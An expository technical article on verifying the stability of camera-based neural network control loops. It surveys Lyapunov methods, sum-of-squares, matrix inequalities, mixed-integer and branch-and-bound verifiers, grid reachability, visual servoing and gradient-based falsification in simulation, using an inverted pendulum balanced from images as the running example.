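# Verifying the Stability of Control from Camera Images

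## A control loop with a camera in it, and what it means for it to be stable

A vision-based control system steers a machine using images from a camera. The camera takes a picture, a controller turns the picture into a command for a motor or a brake, the machine moves, and the movement changes the next picture. Engineers build drones, humanoid robots and self-driving cars this way, and the controller is now often a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that a computer has tuned on data. Stability analysis is the study of whether this cycle settles where its designers want it to, and from which starting situations. Control theorists have had tools for this since Aleksandr Lyapunov's work of 1892, but the tools work best when the controller receives a few exact measurements. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based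 Neural Feedback Systems*, describe verification as still largely open for controllers that receive images.

### The loop in equations

Three equations describe the loop. In the notation of Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, they are:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

y(t) = h(x(t))

u(t) = K(y(t), y(t−1), u(t−1), …, y(t−N+1), u(t−N+1))

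Time t advances in short, equal steps. The state x is the short list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that determine how the machine will move next. The action u is the command to the motor, and the dynamics f give the next state from the present state and action. The image y is a long list of pixel values, and the camera map h gives the image the camera produces in each state. The policy K computes an action from the last N images and the actions taken between them. Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives the closed loop, a system that runs by itself. Stability is a property of the whole closed loop, so it can't be determined from the network alone.

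Physics gives a formula for f, but h usually has none. It is available only through a camera or rendering software that returns an image for any chosen state. The lack of a formula for h is the main reason the standard tools fail on pixels.

Writing y = h(x) also assumes that the image depends only on the state. Havens and colleagues make this assumption explicit by taking the scene to be static. This fails outdoors, because the same car at the same spot produces different images at noon and in rain. Akinwande and colleagues therefore give the camera map a second input, y = h(x, ξ), where ξ represents conditions such as lighting and weather and ranges over a stated set. A controller that receives the state directly is the special case h(x, ξ) = x. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the extra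 input as random, drawn at each step from an unknown probability distribution that characterises the environment. This leads to claims about probabilities, whereas using a set leads to claims about every condition in it.

### One network, or a perception network and a controller

An end-to-end policy is a single learned function from images to actions. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, write the loop as s(t+1) = f(s(t), C(P(s(t)))), where s is the state, P is the camera and C is the network. This design goes from pixels to command without producing an estimate of where the machine is.

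The alternative splits K into a perception network and a controller that uses the network's output. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) consider a car with a dashboard camera. The network estimates part of the state, such as the car's position, from each image, and an ordinary controller treats the estimate as a somewhat noisy measurement. They call this arrangement a virtual sensor and write its output as Cx + e, where Cx is the true value of the estimated quantity and e is the network's error. In *Synthesizing Stable Reduced-Order Visuomotor Policies for Nonlinear Systems via Sums-of-Squares Optimization*, Chou and Tedrake (2023) use a network to locate a few keypoints, points rigidly attached to the robot, and feed their coordinates to a low-degree polynomial controller that never reconstructs the full state.

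Together, the two parts are still a function from images to actions, so every definition below applies to both designs. With the split design, an engineer can compare the network's estimate of a pendulum's angle with the true angle and state a bound on e. This isn't possible for the numbers inside an end-to-end policy, because they have no true values to compare them with. However, end-to-end learning has done well on difficult tasks, as Dean and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not require anyone to decide beforehand which features of the image matter. Chou and Tedrake dispute that stabilising a robot from images requires such a complex controller. Once a network has reduced the image to keypoints, their simple polynomials balance pendulums and hold quadrotors in place.

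### A pendulum balanced from two pictures

The running example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at its base must keep upright. Its state has two numbers, the angle θ from upright and the angular speed q:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + q(t)·dt

q(t+1) = q(t) + [(g/l)·sin θ(t) − (μ/(m·l²))·q(t) + (1/(m·l²))·sat(u(t))]·dt

Here g is the acceleration of gravity and dt is 0.02 seconds. The sine term is gravity, which pushes the rod further from upright. The next term is friction, and the last is the motor's torque, which "sat" caps at a limit. The constants come from *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020), which studied the pendulum with a controller that receives θ and q directly. They are mass m = 0.15 kg, length l = 0.5 m, friction μ = 0.5 N·m·s/rad and a torque limit of 0.7 N·m. Gravity's torque is m·g·l·sin θ,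 which reaches about 0.74 N·m when the rod is horizontal, slightly more than the motor can supply. The motor's maximum torque balances gravity at roughly 72 degrees. A rod released at rest between that angle and the horizontal falls, whatever the controller does.

Havens and colleagues replaced the two numbers with the last two colour images from a simulator. Each image is 84 by 84 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the two images contain 42,336 numbers. One image would not be enough because it does not show speed. A rod leaning five degrees to the left looks the same whether it is rising or falling, but the two cases require different torques. By the first equation, (θ(t) − θ(t−1))/dt equals q(t−1), so the change in angle between the two images gives the exact speed at the previous step. Calculating the current speed also requires the torque applied in between, which the general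 form of K can take as an input.

With this kind of memory, the next state depends on the previous image as well as the current one, so θ and q alone no longer determine what the closed loop does. The solution is to enlarge the state. Chou and Tedrake append the controller's internal memory to the robot's state. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) use controllers that include a state estimator, and they append the estimation error. For the pendulum, we can append the previous angle and speed. We must also specify the "previous" image that the policy receives at time zero, because otherwise a starting angle and speed do not determine a trajectory. From here on, x is the enlarged state and F is the closed-loop map, so x(t+1) = F(x(t)).

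### Equilibrium, region of attraction, Lyapunov function

An equilibrium is a state x* with F(x*) = x*, so the loop stays there if nothing disturbs it. For the upright pendulum, this requires the policy to output zero torque when the pendulum is upright. Yin and colleagues ensured this by setting the constant terms in their network to zero, so that zero input gives zero output. This does not work for images, because the pixel values in a picture of an upright pendulum are not all zero. Yang and colleagues subtract the network's output at the goal from its output at every state, which would also work for images as long as the goal always looks the same. Without such a correction, a policy that responds to the upright image with a slight torque has its equilibrium slightly off upright, if it has one at all.

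*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) collects the standard definitions for systems that move in steps. An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of it stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and every trajectory that starts close enough also converges to it. Convergence alone does not guarantee stability. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites a classical example by Vinograd in which all trajectories converge to the equilibrium, but some that start arbitrarily near it first move far away.

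The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to x*. An invariant set is a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside. (Some authors write "positively" or "forward" invariant, since only the future counts.)

Nobody can run infinitely many trajectories for infinitely long, and Lyapunov's idea avoids having to. Find a continuous function V that is zero at x*, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, rather as the energy of a swinging object falls through friction. Let B be a closed, bounded region around x*, and let S be the sublevel set of states in B with V(x) < ρ. Suppose that for every x in S the next state F(x) lies in B and V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. Then:

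1. V(F(x)) ≤ V(x) < ρ and F(x) is in B, so F(x) is in S, and the loop never leaves S.
2. Hence V(x(t)) ≤ (1 − κ)^t·V(x(0)), which tends to zero, and since V is zero only at x*, x(t) tends to x*.

So S is invariant and lies inside the region of attraction. Yang and colleagues make essentially this argument. Bof and colleagues prove a version in which V only has to decrease, with no fixed rate. Their proof is longer because they must rule out V converging to a value above zero.

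In an example from Yang and colleagues, a point in the plane moves according to x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1·u(t), with the controller u = −x. Each step multiplies x by 0.9 and V = |x|² by 0.81. If B is the square from −1 to 1 in each direction, no step leaves B, so the whole square is certified. Earlier methods looked for the largest sublevel set that fits inside B without touching its edge, which here gives only the disc inscribed in the square, about 79 per cent of its area. The condition that F(x) lies in B is easy to overlook, but it is needed because a system that moves in steps can jump out of B to a point where V has not been checked.

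The method is attractive because it checks only a single step. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) states that the verifier does not have to analyze long trajectories. But it must prove the inequality for every state in S, and in a camera loop F contains h. If the search finds no V, the starting states in question may still converge.

### What a verifier may end up claiming

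The strongest claim is that every trajectory from a stated set S converges to the point x*. Perception error usually rules this out. In a one-dimensional version of the example above, suppose the controller acts on x + w, where the error w satisfies |w| ≤ 0.05. Then |x(t+1)| ≤ 0.9·|x(t)| + 0.005, so the state converges to the interval from −0.05 to 0.05 but may never settle at a point within it.

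Convergence to a small set around the equilibrium is still possible. Chou and Tedrake prove that, if the keypoint error is bounded, the robot converges from every state in the certified region to an invariant set around the goal. They also simulated a planar quadrotor from 500 starting states and plotted where it was after ten seconds in each run. Convergence to the equilibrium implies convergence to any set containing it, but the reverse is not true. The size of the set is also part of the claim, because a set that included every angle up to 40 degrees would be of little use for balancing a rod.

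A reach-avoid property has a deadline. In the version of Akinwande and colleagues, every trajectory from the initial set must enter a goal set at some step up to T, and none may touch an unsafe set at any step. A trajectory that enters the goal set need not stay there. One benchmark of Geng and colleagues is a pendulum in a different simulator. Its angle must come down to 0.15 radians, about 9 degrees, at some point within 20 steps of 0.05 seconds, so a rod that swings past upright and falls over on the other side satisfies the property.

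Convergence implies the "reach" half, provided the goal set includes some margin around the place the loop converges to. A decay rate also gives a deadline. With the factor 0.81, V drops to a hundredth of its starting value in 22 steps. Convergence does not imply the "avoid" half because, as Meng and colleagues note, a system may have to cross an unsafe region to get to its target. A Lyapunov proof rules this out only if the invariant set S contains no unsafe states. Conversely, a reach-avoid proof becomes a convergence proof when the goal set lies inside an already certified region of attraction, since the state converges once it enters that region.

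Safety is a different property from stability. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) explains the difference with two terms from computer science. Safety means that bad things never happen, which amounts to invariance, and liveness means that good things eventually happen, as in asymptotic stability. A pendulum that swings between −10 and 10 degrees forever is safe under a 12-degree limit but never converges. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes the one implication that does hold, which is that an asymptotically stable set must be invariant. Trajectories that start inside the set therefore stay there, but a trajectory that starts outside may still pass through unsafe states on its way in.

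The remaining kind of claim is a probability of success. Peper and colleagues aim for statements of the form "with confidence 1 − γ, the system in this environment satisfies the property with probability at least 1 − β". The probability 1 − β covers chance in a single run, while the confidence 1 − γ covers whether the probabilistic model behind the calculation fits the environment in which the machine will operate, given limited data from it. Their properties, such as reaching a goal, can be checked in a finite run, so the probability does not apply to convergence in the limit. A reach-avoid proof that covers every starting state and every condition gives success with probability one under any distribution over them. But a success probability of 0.999 does not provide such a proof, because the failing runs may all come from one small region of starting states, where the machine may fail every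 time.

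## Trying the standard region-of-attraction tools, and where they stop

Control engineers have several methods for computing a region of attraction when the controller receives the state directly. Each method takes a description of the machine and the policy and returns a set of starting states, usually smaller than the true region. The methods require this description in different forms, and a camera does not fit any of those forms.

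### Sum-of-squares programs

A polynomial is never negative if it equals a sum of squared polynomials. For instance, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². To find such a sum for a polynomial p, a solver lists the products of the variables up to half the degree of p in a vector z. It then searches for a matrix Q, with no negative eigenvalues, such that p = zᵀQz. This problem is convex, so the solver can't get stuck at a local optimum. When the dynamics, the policy and V are all polynomials, the Lyapunov conditions are polynomial inequalities, which a sum-of-squares program can prove.

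V only has to decrease inside the region where V < 1. To prove that it does, the solver looks for a sum-of-squares multiplier s such that −V̇ − s·(1 − V) is also a sum of squares, where V̇ is the rate of change of V in continuous time. Inside the region, s·(1 − V) is not negative, so V̇ can't be positive.

Havens and colleagues use a test system for which this works perfectly. The state moves according to ẋ = −(1 − xᵀMx)·x, where M is a matrix with positive eigenvalues. Taking V = xᵀMx gives V̇ = −2V·(1 − V), and the multiplier s = 2V leaves a remainder of zero. Every state with V < 1 therefore converges. States with V = 1 stand still and those with V > 1 move away, so the certified ellipsoid is the whole region of attraction. But a solver that must find V and s has more coefficients to search over as the number of states grows. With polynomials of degree six, the vector z has 10 entries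 for two states and 286 for ten. Havens and colleagues report that sum-of-squares methods have difficulty with this system above ten states, and that the published results went up to eight.

A deep network is also far from a low-degree polynomial, a problem that Chou and Tedrake's polynomial keypoint controllers avoid.

### Linear matrix inequalities with sector bounds

The method of Yin and colleagues handles a neural network by separating its linear weights from its nonlinear activation functions. The graph of an activation function such as tanh lies between two straight lines. For inputs v between −a and a, tanh(v) lies between αv and v, where α = tanh(a)/a. This is called a sector bound, and it is the only property of the function that the proof uses.

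In the one-dimensional loop x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) − 0.5·tanh(x(t)), the sector bound lets us write tanh(x) as s·x, with s between α and 1. Each step then multiplies x by 1.1 − 0.5s, which is below 1 if s exceeds 0.2. The proof fails over the whole line, where s can be close to zero, but succeeds for |x| up to 4.99, where s stays just above 0.2. The true region ends just short of 5, so the method finds almost all of it. With a real network it misses more of the region, because it lets each neuron's slope vary independently within its sector, although all the neurons depend on the same state.

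For a network, the solver looks for a matrix P and one nonnegative multiplier per neuron. P defines V = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*). One matrix inequality ensures that V falls at every step for any activations that satisfy the sector bounds. Another keeps the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 inside the range where those bounds hold. Both inequalities are linear in P and the multipliers, so the problem is convex.

The user must supply the equilibrium and a model of the machine. The model can be linear, or it can add nonlinear parts that have similar bounds. For the pendulum, Yin and colleagues write sin θ as θ minus a remainder, which lies between 0 and 0.087·θ for angles up to 0.73 radians (about 42 degrees). They also assume that the inputs to the first layer stay within ±0.1. The certified ellipsoid must fit inside both limits. Wider limits leave more room for the ellipsoid but loosen the sectors, so the user has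 to try several values.

Their network has two layers of 32 neurons, with 1,120 weights. This is about the practical limit, since Havens and colleagues find that the approach scales poorly beyond a thousand parameters. On this example, their own unproven, simulation-based estimate had several times the volume of the certified ellipsoid. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) extends this kind of constraint to machines in which the action multiplies the state, but its method is also conservative.

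Yin and colleagues allow the controller to receive measurements instead of the state, provided that the measurements are Cx for a fixed matrix C. The first layer's weights W then become WC, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. This extension doesn't cover camera images, because no fixed matrix maps a rod's angle to a picture of the rod.

### Mixed-integer verification

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which returns its input v if v is positive and zero otherwise. If v lies between −m and M, four linear inequalities and one variable z, which must be 0 or 1, describe the output w exactly:

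w ≥ 0,  w ≥ v,  w ≤ M·z,  w ≤ v + m·(1 − z)

If the dynamics and V are also piecewise linear, a mixed-integer solver can search for the state at which the decrease condition fails by the largest amount. It either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. The search is difficult because N neurons allow up to 2^N settings of the switches, although the solver can discard many of them without examining each one. Yang and colleagues point out that the user must also replace the true dynamics with a piecewise linear approximation.

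Recent tools enclose the nonlinear dynamics between piecewise linear surfaces, so that the proof also covers the approximation error. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares two such mixed-integer tools with other verifiers on twelve benchmarks. The benchmarks test reach-avoid properties, not regions of attraction, but they show what size of loop a verifier can handle. The mixed-integer tools supported only four of the twelve, mainly because the other controllers did not use ReLU. On a four-state unicycle model over 50 steps, the two tools took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds.

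Akinwande and colleagues' method took 79 seconds. It computes linear upper and lower bounds for the network and the dynamics together on a graphics processor, and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. It proved six of the eight true properties, for systems with up to six states. It also computed reachable sets for a twelve-state airplane in under 15 seconds, although the property required of that airplane was false. No tool in the comparison solved a twelve-state quadrotor problem over 50 steps.

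### Learned Lyapunov functions checked by branch and bound

Here V is a neural network or a quadratic function, trained together with the controller. Training on sampled states doesn't prove stability, so a verifier checks the result afterwards. In each box of states, it replaces each activation with a line above and a line below, which gives a lower bound on how much V falls anywhere in the box. If the bound is positive, V falls everywhere in the box and the box is verified. If not, the verifier cuts the box in two and checks each half, because the lines fit more closely on smaller boxes. This procedure is called branch and bound.

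The verifier works on boxes, but V needs to decrease only in the region S, the part of the box B where V(x) < ρ. Yang and colleagues therefore check that, at every state in B, either V falls by the required fraction and the next state is in B, or V(x) is at least ρ. A box that lies wholly outside S passes without further work.

Other studies have since enlarged the certified regions. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) requires only that a weighted average of V over the next few steps be lower than its present value. With three steps instead of one, the certified region of a pendulum roughly doubled, and that of a planar quadrotor with six states grew by about 10 per cent. However, verification takes longer and the guarantee is weaker. Every trajectory that starts in S still converges, but it may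 leave S for a while first.

The cost of the check rises steeply with the number of states. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use bounds on the second and third derivatives of V so that larger boxes pass. With a two-layer V and a graphics processor, checking the decrease took:

| System | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
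| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 13 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 506 seconds |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours |

The times were measured on different machines, so the comparison is rough, but each additional pair of states multiplied the time by about 19, then 38, then 68. Theory predicts this kind of growth. In the simplest version of the check, the worst-case number of boxes is proportional to (√n·K/δ)ⁿ, where n is the number of states, δ is the required precision, and K limits how fast the checked expression can change as the state changes. Doubling K therefore multiplies the worst-case number of boxes by 2ⁿ. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) likewise leaves high-dimensional systems to future work.

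Wei and colleagues also exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from the decrease check, because they allow for disturbances that never stop. They prove that the system converges to a small set. With the same method, they certified an invariant region for the pendulum that covered 72 to 75 per cent of the states considered, compared with 23 per cent for a standard linear design.

Branch and bound has also produced the first proofs for networks that receive measurements instead of the full state. Yang and colleagues certified a pendulum controller that receives only the angle, with the torque limited to a third of gravity's maximum, and a planar quadrotor with incomplete measurements. The controller includes an observer, a network that updates an estimate x̂ of the state:

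x̂(t+1) = f(x̂(t), u(t)) + φ(x̂(t), y(t) − h(x̂(t))) − φ(x̂(t), 0)

The first term predicts the next state from the dynamics. The network φ then corrects this prediction using the difference between the actual measurement y and the measurement h(x̂) expected from the estimate. If the estimate is exact, this difference is zero, the two φ terms cancel, and the next estimate is also exact. The verifier must cover every combination of true state and estimation error, so the pendulum has four dimensions to verify instead of two. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* notes the same increase and the extra network to verify.

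This design comes closest to what a camera loop needs, but the observer has to evaluate h at every step while the machine runs, and the verifier has to bound h over whole boxes of states. Both are easy when h picks the angle out of the state. With a camera, the observer would have to render the picture it expects at x̂, and the verifier would have to bound the pictures that all the states in a box could produce.

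### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid

Instead of searching for a Lyapunov function, we can compute backwards from the goal. Let l(x) be a function that is negative inside the goal set and positive outside it. Start with W₀ = l and repeat

W(k+1)(x) = min( l(x), max over disturbances d of W(k)(F(x, d)) )

A state x has W(k)(x) < 0 if and only if the loop started from x enters the goal set within k steps under every possible disturbance. If the goal set is a certified region of attraction, all of these states converge. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation.

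The computer stores W at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. The dynamics and policy don't need a particular form, and the resulting region can have any shape. But with 100 points per dimension, two state variables need 10,000 values and six need a trillion, which take eight terabytes to store. The method is rarely used for more than five or six state variables. The interpolated W is also only an approximation unless someone bounds its error.

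A grid is the only one of these tools that works on a camera loop without modification, because it needs only the value of F at chosen points. In the pendulum example, the image depends only on the angle, so two hundred rendered images, one for each angle on the grid, would supply every pair of images the policy could receive at grid points. This would give a good estimate of the region but not a proof, because nothing limits how the image changes between neighbouring angles.

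### 42,336 pixel values and two states

Havens and colleagues identify three obstacles to using the standard tools in a camera loop: the policy is too large, the camera map has no formula, and the action depends on past images.

The size of the policy matters most for matrix inequalities and mixed-integer programs. Havens's image policies begin with four convolutional layers of 32 channels each, which apply small filters across the picture. One such layer with a 40 by 40 output would have 51,200 neurons. The matrix inequality has roughly one row per neuron, so its matrix would have more than 2.5 billion entries. Bound propagation scales much better. Yang and colleagues chose their verifier partly because it had already handled large image-recognition networks.

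Using the enlarged state allows methods that assume the action is computed from the current state to handle a controller that depends on past images, with a moderate amount of extra computation. The previous picture of the pendulum shows only the previous angle, so three numbers are enough: the current angle, the current speed and the previous angle. Judging by the times above, branch and bound could handle a three-state system in seconds.

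The missing formula is harder to get around. One could try treating the pixels as the input and letting each vary over some range, as verifiers of image-recognition networks do. If the rod is somewhere between five degrees left and five degrees right of upright, every pixel it might cover would range from the background colour to the rod's colour.

If the rod covers exactly one pixel in a row of 100, the camera can produce 100 different rows. If each pixel may independently be rod or background, there are 2^100 possible rows, about 10^30. One of these has no rod pixels, and most have dozens. For the full image, the ranges likewise allow two rods, a rod in pieces or no rod. The policy was not trained on such images, so it may respond to them with any torque up to the limit. The verifier has to include these responses, some of which push the rod further in the direction it is already falling,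 so no starting state can pass.

Bounding the two images separately also loses the information about speed. The ranges allow the rod to be five degrees left in the first image and five degrees right in the second. With 0.02 seconds between images, this would mean a speed of 8.7 radians per second, even if the real rod is hardly moving.

Branch and bound normally tightens loose bounds by splitting the input range into smaller boxes, but splitting each of the 42,336 pixel ranges just once would produce 2^42,336 boxes. Nearly all of them contain no picture the camera could take, and the verifier can't rule those out without a description of the camera. By contrast, dividing the angle and the speed into a thousand intervals each gives only a million boxes, and including the previous angle raises the number of dimensions to split only to three.

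The number of linear pieces in a ReLU network depends on the input dimension in the same way. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) divides the input space exactly into the regions where the network is linear, and gives a rule of thumb of about Nⁿ regions for N neurons and n inputs. With 1,000 neurons and two inputs, that is a million regions. With 42,336 inputs, the rule gives more than 2^1,000, the number of possible on-off patterns of 1,000 neurons, so it is no longer a useful limit. The method has handled a camera-guided taxiing aircraft whose whole control loop, written as a function of its few states, had about 100,000 pieces.

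So the boxes should be boxes of states. But for each box, the verifier needs a bound on every action the policy could choose there, and hence on every picture the camera could take there. A renderer produces one picture at a time, and rendering a finite number of them doesn't bound the pictures at the states in between unless we also know how fast the picture can change with the state.

### Pictures that change in steps, and a target that is not an equilibrium

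The usual way to fill the gaps between samples is to assume a limit on the rate of change, like the constant K above. A digital picture has no such limit because each colour value is one of 256 levels. As the rod turns, the picture stays exactly the same over a small range of angles and then jumps. Blurring the rod's edge makes the jumps smaller and more frequent but does not remove them. Proofs that rely on a smooth or continuous loop, including those that follow the derivatives of V, therefore don't apply directly.

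The steps also limit how well the loop can stabilize the rod. Suppose upright lies inside one of the ranges over which the picture is constant. As long as the rod stays in that range, the policy receives the same two images and applies the same torque. A constant torque can't hold an inverted pendulum. With the mass, length and friction of our example, a small lean doubles about every half second if nothing corrects it. The rod therefore drifts until the picture changes, the policy pushes it back, and the cycle repeats. However well we train it, a policy that sees only the last two images can't make the rod converge exactly to upright, so a proof can at best establish convergence to a small set around upright.

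Errors in reading the picture shift the equilibrium, and for the pendulum we can calculate how far. Suppose that the policy amounts to u = −k·(θ + e), where e is the error in the angle that it extracts from the image. At an equilibrium the torque must cancel gravity. For small angles this means m·g·l·θ = k·(θ + e), and so

θ = −k·e / (k − m·g·l)

For our pendulum, m·g·l is 0.74. With k = 1.5, a one-degree error moves the equilibrium about two degrees in the opposite direction. If the error changes with the lighting, so does the equilibrium. If the error jumps as the rod turns, the equation may have no solution.

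A control loop can miss its target even without a camera. Long and colleagues observe that policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) often settle near the target instead of at it, so they exclude a ball around the target when they test such policies. In those tests, all 10,000 sampled pendulum states and all one million sampled states of a pole on a cart satisfied their condition. These results are evidence of stability but do not prove it. The formal proofs in the same work concern controllers trained together with their certificates.

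### Visual servoing, where the classical analysis works

Engineers proved stability for some camera-based control loops long before end-to-end policies existed. In image-based visual servoing, software tracks a few points in the picture, and the controller moves the camera until those points reach chosen positions. The stability analysis uses the coordinates of the tracked points instead of pixels, and geometry gives a formula for how those coordinates change.

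Let x and y now be the horizontal and vertical position of a point in the image, divided by the focal length, and let Z be its distance along the camera's axis. The camera moves with velocities v₁, v₂, v₃ to the right, downwards and forwards, and turns at rates ω₁, ω₂, ω₃ about the same axes. For a stationary point, Ke, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Fast Initialization Method for Neural Network Controllers*, give the standard equations:

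ẋ = −v₁/Z + x·v₃/Z + x·y·ω₁ − (1 + x²)·ω₂ + y·ω₃

ẏ = −v₂/Z + y·v₃/Z + (1 + y²)·ω₁ − x·y·ω₂ − x·ω₃

The first term of each says that a point moves left in the picture when the camera moves right, and moves faster when it is near. The coefficients of the six velocities form the interaction matrix:

L = [ −1/Z, 0, x/Z, xy, −(1 + x²), y ; 0, −1/Z, y/Z, 1 + y², −xy, −x ]

The semicolon separates its two rows. Each further point adds two more rows.

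Let e be the list of differences between the current and the desired coordinates, and v the six velocities, so that ė = L·v. We would like e to shrink at a steady rate, ė = −λ·e. The usual control law is

v = −λ·L̂⁺·e

where L̂ is an estimate of L, because the controller rarely knows Z exactly, and L̂⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which gives the velocities that come closest to producing the desired movement. With V = ½·|e|², the closed loop satisfies

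V̇ = −λ·eᵀ·L·L̂⁺·e

If eᵀ·L·L̂⁺·e is positive for every nonzero e, V falls and the points move to their places.

This condition usually holds only near the goal. Fixing all six degrees of freedom of a camera takes at least three points, but three points can look the same from several positions, so engineers generally use four or more. Four points have eight image coordinates, while the camera has only six velocity components. The matrix L·L̂⁺ then has a rank of at most six, and for some nonzero errors e the control law gives zero velocity, so the camera can stop with the points still out of place. Close to the goal, no camera position produces such an error, which is why the proof works locally. Further away, the estimate L̂ is also less accurate, and points may leave the image.

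A task with a single point is simpler. Ke and colleagues fly a small quadcopter into a balloon at a fixed forward speed, steering sideways and vertically to keep the balloon in the centre of the picture. Without rotation, the first equation reduces to ẋ = (x·v₃ − v₁)/Z. If the controller uses an estimated distance Ẑ and chooses v₁ = (v₃ + λ·Ẑ)·x, then ẋ = −λ·(Ẑ/Z)·x. The balloon still approaches the centre when the estimated distance is wrong, but at a different speed.

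Ke and colleagues used two small neural networks as their controller instead of this formula. They used a model to search for commands that make V fall at a suitable rate, then trained the networks, each with three layers of 16 neurons, to reproduce those commands. In simulation, the balloon still moved to the centre when they gave the networks a constant distance of 10 metres, as we would expect from the formula.

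To check the trained networks, they sampled many states and computed the sign of V̇ at each. V was falling at almost all of them. The exceptions were states with the balloon near the centre of the picture and less than 10 metres away. A small error in the network's output at the centre explains them. If the network commands a slight sideways speed b when it should command none, the balloon drifts across the picture at a rate of b/Z, which grows as the distance Z shrinks. The balloon therefore settles slightly off centre. The quadcopter still hits it if the offset is small compared with the balloon's apparent size.

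An ordinary Lyapunov proof allows no such exceptions. Ke and colleagues instead appeal to "almost Lyapunov" conditions. According to Gill and Constantiescu's summary in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), these conditions certify stability when there are only a few violations, of limited size, near the equilibrium. But sampling can't establish how large the violating regions are or rule out others between the samples. Gill and Constantiescu plotted the violations of their own learned function for a pendulum and also did not carry out the formal check.

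The quadcopter reached the balloon in a real flight, at a final speed of 15 metres per second. The plotted stability check fixed the turning rate at zero, but the real quadcopter turned considerably during the first two and a half seconds. The model also assumed that the quadcopter carries out velocity commands instantly, and it included no errors from the network that finds the balloon in the image. The flight is encouraging evidence that these omitted effects were harmless in this case, but the Lyapunov calculation does not account for them.

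Visual servoing can be analysed because the interaction matrix and a point tracker together substitute for the missing formula for h. Any method for end-to-end policies, or for perception networks in general, needs a different substitute, such as a bound on the perception error, a learned model that generates images, or an exact geometric description of the scene. The resulting proof is only as good as that substitute. The easiest substitute is a simulator that renders an image for any state we choose. We can use it to find starting states from which the loop fails, but not to prove stability over a whole region.

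## Testing in simulation: searching for failing starts and counting successful runs

With a simulator that renders images, we can run the whole closed loop from any starting state. Havens and colleagues use such runs to estimate the region of attraction without a Lyapunov function or a formula for the camera. Their estimate is the largest ball of starting states in which a search finds no failure.

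### Replacing convergence with a test after T steps

A simulation has to stop at some point, so the method replaces convergence with a condition that a finite run can check. Place the target at the origin of the state space, and let g(ξ) be the state that the loop reaches T steps after starting from ξ. The start ξ passes if

|g(ξ)|² ≤ δ

for some small number δ. Since δ limits the squared distance, δ = 0.01 requires the final state to be within 0.1 of the target.

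A rod that has only just begun to fall at step T still passes the test, and one that is slowly approaching upright may fail it. Havens and colleagues prove that a start lies in the region of attraction exactly when, for every δ above zero, it passes at every T beyond some point.

We wouldn't want to take this limit for a camera loop, because the rod settles only in a small set around upright and almost no start would pass for every δ. The region is worth estimating when δ is slightly larger than needed to contain this set.

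### Searching a ball for its worst start

A ball of radius r passes if its worst start passes. The task is therefore to maximise L(ξ) = |g(ξ)|² over all ξ with |ξ| ≤ r. Havens and colleagues do this with projected gradient descent, a method that researchers use to find small changes to a picture that make an image classifier mislabel it. Here the search changes the starting state and leaves the pixels to the simulator. (It climbs instead of descending, but the name has stuck.) It works as follows:

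1. Pick a random start ξ in the ball.
2. Simulate T steps from ξ and compute L(ξ). If L(ξ) exceeds δ, the ball contains a failing start and the search is over.
3. Estimate the gradient ∇L(ξ), the direction in which L rises fastest.
4. Replace ξ by Π(ξ + α·∇L(ξ)) and return to step 2. Here α is a step size, and Π moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it.

In most of their experiments they used a faster version of step 4. If the ball is as large as it can be without containing a failure, the worst start should be on its surface. So the search can jump straight to the surface point in the direction of the gradient:

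ξ ← r·∇L(ξ) / |∇L(ξ)|

The ball can also be an ellipsoid |Cξ| ≤ r, where the matrix C sets its shape. The update is then ξ ← r·(CᵀC)⁻¹·∇L(ξ) / |C⁻ᵀ·∇L(ξ)|.

If the machine, the sensor and the policy all have formulas, software can compute the gradient exactly by working backwards through the T steps. With a camera it can't, so the method estimates the slope in each state variable by changing that variable slightly:

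∂L/∂ξⱼ ≈ [L(ξ + ε·eⱼ) − L(ξ)] / ε

Here eⱼ is a unit step in the j-th variable. One run gives L(ξ), and each variable needs one more, so a machine with n state variables needs n + 1 runs. The pendulum needs three. More pixels make each run slower but don't add runs. Using the same method to find the worst change to the pixels themselves would be impractical, since there are 42,336 of them to vary.

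A digital camera image changes in jumps, so ε should be large enough to span several of them. The result is then an average slope, which is more useful to the search than the slope between two jumps.

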